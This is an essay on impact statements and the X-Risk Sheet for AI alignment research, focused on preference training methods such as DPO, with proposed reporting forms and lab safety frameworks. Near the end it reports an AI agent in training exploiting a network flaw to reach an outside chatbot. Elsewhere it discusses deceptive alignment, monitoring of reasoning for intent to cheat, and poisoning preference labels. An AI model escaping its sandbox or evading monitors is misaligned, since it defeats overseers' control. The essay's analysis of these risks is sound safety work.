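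Almost any preference training paper would need a tick in box 12, which lists helpfulness and executing clear instructions. The hypothetical DPO variant that gives less weight to doubtful labels would need one there, and probably in box 7 too, because it learns from human judgments. Most competing methods would get the same ticks, so a reader comparing them would have to rely on the written answers.

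The sheet also lacks a separate question about misuse, so authors have to bring it up under direct effects or red teaming. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how a method affects general capability, but none of the 15 questions requires authors to report a measurement.

### A preference training paper that argues against itself

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) studies what happens when the people who supply preferences differ in expertise. RLHF normally treats all comparisons as if they came from one person, but a doctor may judge medical summaries more reliably than a lawyer does, and legal ones less reliably.

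They represented reliability with a number, $\beta$, in the formula for human choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model in RLHF. Suppose summary A is better than B by 1.1, as in the earlier example. A rater with $\beta = 3$ picks A 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a rater with $\beta = 1$ and 53% for one with $\beta = 0.1$. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let $\beta$ depend on both the rater and the pair, so an algorithm has to work out which rater to ask about each pair.

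Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with four simulated raters on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. When the algorithm chose a rater at random for each comparison, the average final reward was 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When it always chose the most reliable rater, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The size of the gain on the pole task is uncertain because results varied so much among the five runs. The algorithm also had direct access to each rater's reliability, which a developer working with real people would have to estimate. The researchers presented their main contribution as demonstrating the problem, not solving it.

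Their limitations paragraph is conventional. They mention the simulated raters, the simple tasks and the lack of a solution, and suggest future work on each. Someone who read only that paragraph would learn nothing about misuse or general capability.

The completed sheet, in an appendix, is much more revealing. Answering the red-teaming question, Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote that reward modeling had already improved capabilities, including a "recent remarkable improvement in natural language generation", and that further progress could hasten existential risk. They added that it might reduce the expertise needed to train a model for a particular purpose, and so let more people use advanced AI for antisocial ends. The DPO team, by contrast, described a lower barrier to preference training only as a benefit.

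Daniels-Koch and Freedman also explained why they still expected the work to do more good than harm. AI developers can easily train a system to maximize something measurable, such as clicks or profit, but it is harder to train one to do good alignment research, because nobody can write down a formula for that. Better reward models could narrow this gap and stop safety-related abilities from falling behind. The paper called the outcome uncertain and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the counterargument.

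From this, a reader can see that the conclusion depends on better reward models helping more with hard-to-define safety work than with hard-to-define commercial work, such as building a more appealing chatbot. The paper has no evidence on this, and the success of InstructGPT suggests that the commercial effect can be large. Daniels-Koch and Freedman conceded that the details of their problem were unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views on reward modeling in general. A reader who agrees with Habryka about the harm from RLHF therefore has little reason to make an exception for this paper.

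An ordinary impact statement could have contained all of this, but conference rules would not have required it. This short paper with small experiments says several times that better preference training could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. None of the prominent RLHF and DPO papers discussed earlier mentions this risk.

The sheet also brought out technical weaknesses. Daniels-Koch and Freedman answered the box questions in sentences, and under result fragility they wrote that they had chosen the experimental settings "somewhat arbitrarily" and that their results depend on the standard formula for how people choose. Neither admission appears in their limitations paragraph. Their answer on whether general aptitude predicts the skill was less informative, since they wrote only "No."

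### From precise answers to bare ticks

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) introduces a dataset of 6,707 questions for testing whether AI can predict events such as elections and conflicts. In their completed sheet, the researchers hoped better forecasts would help leaders avoid wars, but admitted that the effect on general capability was "currently unclear". They also gave the most unusual answer in any completed sheet, writing that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if side effects on capability proved hard to avoid even when researchers concentrated on engineering better forecasting systems.

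The team didn't say how large a side effect would be too large, or how to measure it, so two readers could disagree about whether the condition had been met. But the condition does show what kind of result would count against the project. The team also ticked box 12, because better forecasting could lead to better planning, and explained why it expected the benefits to be greater.

The same sheet gives specific examples of false confidence. Leaders who see a 3% chance of a disaster may act as though it cannot happen, or may put off a decision until a more certain forecast arrives. They could make these mistakes even if every probability were accurate.

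Researchers who developed ways to read and steer a model's internal states discussed the risk of false confidence in their answer on red teaming. They suggested that their results might make people worry less about deceptive AI, and so encourage companies or countries to race. But elsewhere in the sheet, they described their progress on deception in confident terms, which could have that effect.

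A team that built a benchmark for automated attacks on chat models warned that tools for finding failures could make AI more reliable, which would give companies a stronger economic reason to let it act on its own. The team judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. It also reported that its defensive training had not significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench. Few other answers in these sheets are based on a measurement, and MT-Bench is a reasonable choice because its scores largely track general capability.

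Researchers who tested whether models give logically consistent answers wrote that they deliberately left out all ideas for improving capability. This is a real precaution, but readers cannot check what was left out. On red teaming, they conceded that efforts to pass their tests might improve capability, but argued that all evaluation work carries this risk. Xu and colleagues made a similar argument in their NeurIPS checklist. The consistency researchers were more useful on false confidence, warning that a model could pass every test and still be unsafe.

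Long answers can also be mostly reassuring. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) argue that AI has to fit the values of individuals, organizations, nations and humanity, and that these values must also fit one another. They acknowledge that someone could use the framework to create conflict between AI systems with different values. But they dismiss the danger, arguing that malicious actors already know how to "sow discord and evil", so the framework would mainly help people with good intentions.

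That may be true of a short conceptual paper. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any publication about a known type of harm, and Hou and Green don't consider whether a clearer account might help less experienced offenders. They also ticked box 14, which indicates that safety improves along with other capabilities or the study of AI, without explaining in their written answers which they meant.

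Even the example sheets by Hendrycks and Mazeika vary in quality. One is for a mathematical proof that, under weak assumptions, ideal decision-makers tend to seek power. Its whole answer to the red-teaming question is "N/A". A proof may well have no effect on capability, but the question also covers other ways to hasten existential risk, and a devil's advocate could have found something to write.

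In the sheet for their own work on moral behavior in text-based games, they disclosed that they had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, and that this contributed to capabilities research. But they left box 12 blank because similar tools already existed and the change was a minor part of the work. Another team might have ticked it, since the list for box 12 includes efficiency. A reader who looked only at the boxes would have missed the disclosure.

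### How widely researchers have used it

At least six papers published between 2022 and 2024 include a completed sheet. Their topics are expertise, forecasting, internal states, attacks on chat models, consistency tests and levels of alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves coauthored the three on forecasting, internal states and attacks. Only the expertise paper, by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, is mainly about preference training.

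None of the six completed sheets dates from 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that use has faded, because there may be more than six and completed sheets are hard to find. Authors put them in appendices under different headings. Daniels-Koch and Freedman, for example, called theirs an "Existential Risk Analysis", so a search for the sheet's official name would miss it. By comparison, thousands of ACL and EMNLP papers a year have included limitations sections since those became compulsory.

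The organizers of a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety offered a $50,000 prize pool for papers that adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, and another $50,000 for the best papers, according to the announcement *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. To qualify for the first pool, authors had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or strategies to reduce it. The announcement did not mention the X-Risk Sheet.

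### Objections to the sheet

The sheet assumes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which many researchers doubt. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that views varied widely and that many people considered the probability low, but they argued that even a small chance of a permanent disaster deserves attention. Still, someone who rejects the premise can't sincerely answer question 1, about how the work is intended to reduce existential risk. Others may stretch their answers. Hou and Green, for instance, connected existential risk with the moderation of social media posts.

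The capability questions depend much less on the premise. Whatever they think about catastrophe, researchers can say whether a method makes models better at reasoning or following instructions, and they can answer the red-teaming question by naming a capability gain alone. For preference training, these are the questions that conference forms most clearly lack.

Another weakness is that nobody has to check the answers. Conferences don't require the sheet, so reviewers have no duty to read it, and it has no score that a paper could fail. The boxes also make the answers harder to check. The instructions tell authors to leave a box blank if the answer is no or the question does not apply, so a blank box looks the same whether they considered the question carefully, thought it irrelevant or skipped it.

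Written answers are easier to check when they are specific. Readers can test whether a defense lowers a model's MT-Bench score or measure how much accuracy is lost in adversarial training, but they have no similar way to check a statement that the benefits probably outweigh the harms.

The sheet is also for researchers who already describe their work as safety research. The teams behind DPO, SimPO and GRPO therefore had little reason to complete it, even though their methods spread much further than those in most safety papers. However, researchers can also fill in the sheet for other people's papers, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did in three of their five examples.

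A reader could do the same for DPO. They would tick box 12, since DPO trains models to be more helpful. For the red-teaming question, they could cite the DPO paper's statement that the method lowers the barrier to training on preferences, and add that this applies to harmful preferences too. Question 9 would be much harder, because the paper's single win rate for dialogue doesn't show how much safety improved. An outsider also can't report failed experiments or arbitrary settings, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman could.

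Perhaps the most serious problem is that authors can argue that almost any method is a net benefit. Question 9 begins "How does this improve safety more than", which assumes that it does. The suggested answers on diffuse effects include documentation, standards and safety culture, and nearly any paper can claim to help with one of these. Hendrycks and Mazeika have good reasons for counting indirect contributions, but counting so many kinds makes weak claims hard to reject.

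Their sheet for a method of detecting hidden, malicious behavior in neural networks follows this pattern. They suggested that reliable detection could encourage the use of AI in weapons by making armed forces trust it more, but replied that the incentive to build such weapons would be strong anyway. They concluded that they were "fairly confident" the research reduced overall risk. The reply is plausible, but they didn't estimate either effect.

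Published sheets should lean toward optimism even if everyone answers honestly and without bias, because a team that expected its work to do more harm than good would probably not publish it. Readers can instead check whether a team named a result that would change its mind, as the sheet's guidance suggests. Of the six teams, only the forecasting researchers did so.

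## Reporting norms that would make self-assessment useful

Authors can fill in an impact statement or an X-Risk Sheet without committing to anything a reader can use or check. Several researchers have proposed better norms, which differ in who would have to act and how early, but none has strong evidence behind it.

### What a useful statement does

A self-assessment is useful if it could change what a reader does, such as which training method a developer chooses, how a reviewer judges a paper, or which weakness a researcher studies. For example, the KTO paper's admission that its method favors the majority could lead a developer to choose another loss. ICML's ready-made statement isn't useful in this way because authors can attach the same two sentences to any paper.

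A self-assessment should include at least one claim that could prove wrong. Nobody can refute "this method may have consequences for society". If a paper states that its method changes scores on five standard capability tests by less than one point, another team can check this by repeating the tests.

Finally, a statement has to be quick to write. In the 2020 survey of researchers, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on theirs. Requiring refutable claims makes this harder, because a measurement takes more work than a general remark. It is easier for researchers who work on preference training, since many of them already compare their method with DPO and run general tests. The SimPO team had most of the relevant numbers and needed only to discuss them as side effects.

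### Who would have to act, and when

Prunkl and colleagues give several reasons for weak statements besides the difficulty of prediction. NeurIPS had not explained exactly what the statements were for or how reviewers would judge them. Employers may press researchers to stress benefits, and motivated reasoning can lead authors to play down risks even without that pressure.

Most of their remedies are for conference organizers, who could explain the purpose of the rule, publish example statements, train reviewers and award prizes for good statements. Organizers could also collect data on whether the rule works and debate its future in public. But they call these suggestions tentative, and they see a dilemma in how much guidance to give, because authors write poor statements with too little and may produce boilerplate if it is very detailed.

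Evidence on such norms comes mainly from other fields. In one British pilot, nanoscientists applying for a grant had to list possible environmental, health and social effects of their work. Very few mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The pilot supports the objection that researchers have poor foresight, and a small team may not be able to afford the specialists who would remedy this.

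Jessica, the statistics blogger, suggests an approach that takes less work, in which authors discuss consequences in the related work section and cite people who have studied them. Researchers already know how to review literature, reviewers already object to missing citations, and authors often write that section early. This could work well for preference training. The DPO paper could have alerted readers to the main misuse of its method in one sentence, by citing Anthropic's warning that anyone can "flip the sign".

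One reader of the post replied that authors would copy the required citations without reading them, and that critics would race to publish the standard paper to cite. The reader argued that empty citations would waste time, as empty statements do, and would also reward bad criticism. The reader proposed exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the rule and comparing the two groups' effects a year later. Random assignment is a good idea, but a method's effects on society are very hard to trace. Organizers could more easily test whether developers who read the statements choose methods differently from those who don't.

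In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) criticize their own field for treating its work as inherently beneficial. Responsible-AI researchers had helped persuade other conferences to require statements about harm, but their own conferences did not explicitly require them. Alignment researchers may also be tempted to assume that their work is inherently beneficial.

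Olteanu and colleagues ask for four separate statements, on the researchers' background and perspective, ethical concerns during the work, limitations, and adverse impacts after publication. In their example, exposing paid workers to harmful content for labeling is an ethical concern during the study, while leading other teams to do the same is an adverse impact of the paper. Preference training papers can raise both problems, because many developers copy their data collection.

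They also advise authors to identify harms before thinking about remedies, to avoid listing only the harms they know how to fix. This is good advice for preference training, because a method paper can't prevent training on harmful preferences. But it fits badly with the NeurIPS scoring system, which reserves the top scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations.

Olteanu and colleagues concede in their own adverse impact statement that writing four statements might overwhelm researchers and discourage them from doing the task properly. Statements about background could also reveal authors' identities to reviewers or expose members of marginalized groups to prejudice. These drawbacks probably outweigh the benefit of a background statement in a paper on a new loss function, but a paper about whose preferences an AI should follow has more reason to include one.

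The most tested proposal is a template for researchers to fill in during a project. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan developed it with 25 researchers, nearly all in industry, and 16 experts on impact assessment, and describe it in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024). The final version has 16 questions. Researchers describe the project and its intended uses, then list the people it might affect, the benefits and the harms. They consider harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and use as intended, so the form would be a natural place to report a gain in general capability. They then rank the risks and plan how to reduce them.

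Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the template for a week on their current projects. They spent between 25 and 150 minutes on it, with an average of 81. Fourteen said it could help them draft an impact statement, and 11 said it added value to their research. One intern, who was building technology to help blind people, had assumed the project could do no harm, but planned to change the design after finding some unintended consequences.

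A statement written just before a deadline can't produce that kind of result. Twelve of the interns were in the early or middle stages of their projects, when changes are still easy to make. Nishi and colleagues' proposal for an early ethics submission relies on the same advantage.

But the study can't show that the template leads to better statements. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group, and they chose not to analyze the completed forms because the projects were unpublished. The results are therefore the opinions of 15 volunteers. Some full-time researchers didn't want to take part because of the time required or the risk that others would steal their ideas, so the average may understate the burden.

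In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) propose a much smaller change. They used a language model to classify 191 position papers, which argue for a view instead of introducing a method. Only one stated explicitly what evidence would count against its thesis. Under their proposal, authors would have to end the introduction by completing the statement that their central claim "would be undermined by the following observation or experiment". Reviewers would ask for a revision if the sentence was missing or empty.

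The classifier labeled all 191 papers as making a testable claim, at least implicitly. Because every paper met this criterion, it is probably too lenient to reveal much. Still, the contrast suggests that authors could often write the sentence if a form required it. Yang and colleagues did not include such a sentence in their introduction.

| Proposal | Who acts | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
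| Prunkl and colleagues: guidance, incentives and public debate | Conference organizers and reviewers | From the call for papers to the decision | Experience with ethics boards and research funders |
| Jessica: impacts discussed in related work | Authors, with reviewers checking citations | While writing the paper | Experience of analyzing impact statements |
| Olteanu and colleagues: four separate statements | Authors and responsible-AI conferences | While writing the paper | Examples of harm from responsible-AI work |
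| Deng and colleagues: 16-question template | Researchers and their employers | Throughout the project | Ratings from 15 interns |
| Yang and colleagues: one sentence on contrary evidence | Authors and conference organizers | On submission | An audit showing that authors rarely write it |

### A short form for preference training papers

These proposals cover all kinds of research, so authors still have to work out which risks apply to their own work. Deng and colleagues found that researchers repeatedly asked for questions specific to their field. For preference training, six questions would cover the main risks. The answers below are for the hypothetical DPO variant that gives less weight to preference pairs whose labels look wrong, and all the results are invented.

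| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Which sense of alignment does the paper claim? | Following instructions and avoiding harmful output. It offers no evidence about unintended goals. |
| How did safety and capability scores change? | Safety rose by 6 points and capability by 4. Ordinary DPO on the same data raised them by 5 and 3. |
| What happened on tests unlike the training data? | Harmful answers fell by half on similar prompts, but only by a tenth in long conversations. |
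| What does the method do if the preferences are bad? | With 20% of labels reversed, it still learned the original preferences. With all labels reversed, it produced a model as harmful as ordinary DPO did. |
| What do the authors release? | The loss and the code, but no model or data. |
| What result would change the authors' view? | A replication in which safety improves no more than with ordinary DPO, or a capability gain above 10 points on a larger model. |

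The answers take about as much space as a typical impact statement and would lead different readers to different decisions. A company that wants a chatbot for long conversations would see that it needs more tests, while a safety researcher would see that most of the improvement came from the preference data and little from the new loss.

Existing papers most often leave out the question about bad preferences. For ordinary DPO, authors could answer it without an experiment, because reversing every label reverses what the model learns. The variant needs more thought because it treats labels that disagree with the general pattern as mistakes. This protects an honest developer from a few malicious raters, but if a propagandist supplies most of the labels, the variant will discount the honest ones and make the propaganda more consistent. A developer who collects votes from the public would want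 to know this before using the variant.

Answering this question carries little risk of helping people misuse the method, since anyone who can train a model can think of reversing the labels, and Anthropic published the idea in 2022. Authors also need only report how the method behaved, not release the harmful data or the resulting model. If a team discovers a form of misuse that isn't obvious, the details don't belong in a public form. The team could name the type of harm there and give the details to someone who can act on them.

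A standard question also makes candor less risky. Prunkl and colleagues note that researchers and their employers may fear legal or political trouble if they highlight a risk. Critics can easily quote a team that is alone in admitting its method can produce a harmful model, but the admission doesn't stand out if every team has to report the same test.

The burden on small groups is a more serious problem. The first, fifth and sixth questions take only a few minutes to answer, but the reversed labels require at least two more training runs and the unfamiliar tests require more evaluation. A university team with a few GPUs could run these on a smaller model or answer "not tested". Reviewers should accept that answer, because knowing what wasn't tested still helps readers, and penalizing it would encourage teams to run a token test. Large companies have less excuse for not testing, since other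 developers are more likely to adopt their methods.

Authors could also ask a language model to fill in the self-assessment form. It could easily write fluent warnings about bias and misuse, and reviewers might not notice. But it can't legitimately supply a result from an experiment nobody ran, and other teams can check the numbers regardless of who wrote the text. Readers need the authors to stand behind the answers, even if a model wrote them. Authors who delegate the form would, however, miss a chance to improve their own work. An intern working on a tool for blind people, for example, decided to change its design only after thinking through its effects.

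The form requires less foresight than an ordinary impact statement because authors describe what they claimed, measured and released, rather than predict how society will use the method. The last question does require judgment, and authors could answer it with a result so extreme that it will never occur. Reviewers can guard against this by asking whether a realistic experiment could produce the result.

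### How much of a safety gain is left over

Even when a paper reports safety and capability results side by side, a reader can't easily tell how much of the safety gain came with greater capability. Starting with Ren and colleagues' capabilities score, researchers could plot existing models' safety scores against their capabilities scores, fit a line, and check whether a new method improves safety more than the line predicts.

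The numbers in this example are invented, and both scores run from 0 to 100. Across existing models, safety scores rise by 0.8 points for each point of capability. The DPO variant adds 4 capability points and 6 safety points. Capability alone predicts a safety gain of 3.2 points, so 2.8 are left over:

$$\text{residual} = \Delta S - b\,\Delta C = 6 - (0.8 \times 4) = 2.8$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the change in the safety score, $\Delta C$ the change in the capability score and $b$ the slope of the line. A positive residual means the model has moved up relative to other models of similar capability, but it may still be less safe than they are. If it started 5 points below the line, it is still 2.2 points below after training.

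A few more invented cases show why authors should never report the residual alone.

| Case | Capability change | Safety change | Safety change predicted by capability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO variant | +4 | +6 | +3.2 | +2.8 |
| Ordinary DPO on the same data | +3 | +5 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| Method with a large capability gain | +20 | +18.8 | +16 | +2.8 |
| Method that only weakens the model | −5 | 0 | −4 | +4 |

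Ordinary DPO accounts for 2.6 of the 2.8 points, so the new loss contributes 0.2. Without the comparison to ordinary DPO, the authors could attribute the effect of their data to the new loss. The method with a large capability gain has the same residual as the variant, although it adds five times as much capability and so matters far more to anyone worried about speeding up AI. The method with the highest residual makes the model no safer and worse at everything else.

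The slope is also uncertain. If it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1, the variant's residual could range from 4.0 at the lowest slope to 1.6 at the highest. Because the line comes from comparing different models, it doesn't show how extra capability would have affected this one. The developers of the most capable models may also have spent the most on safety, in which case the line overstates the effect of capability and the residual understates the effect of the method.

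Measurement error can easily hide a difference this small. Suppose the safety score is the share of 500 prompts that a model handles safely, and the variant raises it from 70% to 76%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the change is about 2.8 points, as large as the residual. With 5,000 prompts it would be about 0.9. Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces the error further, without requiring more prompts.

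Authors could also try several safety tests and report only the one with the best residual. This is a real danger because safety benchmarks labeled as testing the same thing often rank models differently. Choosing the tests before training and reporting all of them would both help. The residual still would not measure misuse, because a method with an excellent residual on honest labels may work just as well on a propagandist's labels.

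### What laboratory documents can lend to a method paper

Some documents about AI safety already have consequences for the people who write them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two internal reports. The Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, and the Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. An internal group of safety leaders reviews both and advises on whether to release the model.

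OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company in advance to specific responses to its findings. Under it, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's leaders can reject the safety group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The company has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These commitments are much stronger than a conference checklist, but the company still largely judges itself.

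System cards give outsiders part of this information, the results of a model's capability and safety tests. A safety case also argues from the evidence to a conclusion about risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes AI harder to analyze with the rigor used in aviation or nuclear power.

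Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the company may halt training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

An incident that autumn shows that, besides a document, such a system needs a way to monitor training runs and interrupt them, which a research paper can't provide. On September 20, an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October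 1 and added two independent barriers.

A method cannot have its own safety case, because whether something is "safe enough" depends on a particular system and its use. DPO, for example, can train both a polite assistant and a propagandist. But a method paper can supply evidence for the safety case of a system trained with that method. A laboratory that wants to argue that its model refuses dangerous requests partly because of how it was trained needs to know where the method worked and where it failed.

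OpenAI's stages suggest that results on unfamiliar tasks would be more valuable to a laboratory than another win rate on ordinary chat. During research, the company relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and internal systems, safety depends more on alignment. OpenAI also tests how easily people can monitor a model, for example whether its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. Researchers who use GRPO or similar methods could report whether their training made that reasoning less revealing.

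A typical preference training paper provides no evidence about some hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from safety-critical industries to frontier AI, includes a case study of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Human ratings of a model's answers can't rule this out. A paper that claims only better instruction following should state that limit, so that laboratories don't cite it as evidence about hazards it doesn't address.

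| Feature of laboratory practice | Could a method paper adopt it? |
|---|---|
| An argument that links each safety claim to evidence | Yes, for claims about the method |
| Thresholds that the developer sets before testing | Yes, as the result that would change the authors' view |
| Separate assessments of capability and safeguards | Yes, as safety and capability scores side by side |
| Reports of problems after release | Partly, since authors can update a preprint but nobody has to collect reports |
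| Authority to delay or stop the work | No, this needs an employer, funder or conference |
| Monitoring of how people use the result | No, once the code is public |
| Outside assessors with access to internal evidence | Only if an institution arranges and pays for it |

Authors can deal with some problems after release on their own, as the SimPO team did when it investigated users' complaints. Confidential reports of misuse are harder to handle, because conferences have no equivalent of a company's security team. Laws can add obligations for companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

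If institutions can do so much more, there may be a case for leaving the assessment entirely to outsiders, who also have less reason to flatter the work. OpenAI has begun to give them a larger role. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors and sets rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors still depend on OpenAI for access.

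Conferences couldn't do this for every paper. NeurIPS received more than 11,000 submissions in 2020, and Prunkl and colleagues point out that even university ethics boards, which have a much narrower task, often disagree about the same study. Outside reviewers also need authors to tell them about failed runs, arbitrary settings and unreported tests. A conference could instead require the short form from everyone and pay independent teams to rerun a few of the reported tests each year, without telling authors in advance which ones.

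Just knowing that someone will read their assessments may lead researchers to write better ones. One expert told Deng and colleagues that assessments at their organization improved drastically once researchers learned that managers and some senior executives would read them. This is one person's account, but a conference could easily test the idea by asking reviewers of some randomly chosen papers to respond to one answer on the form, then comparing what those authors and the others write the following year.
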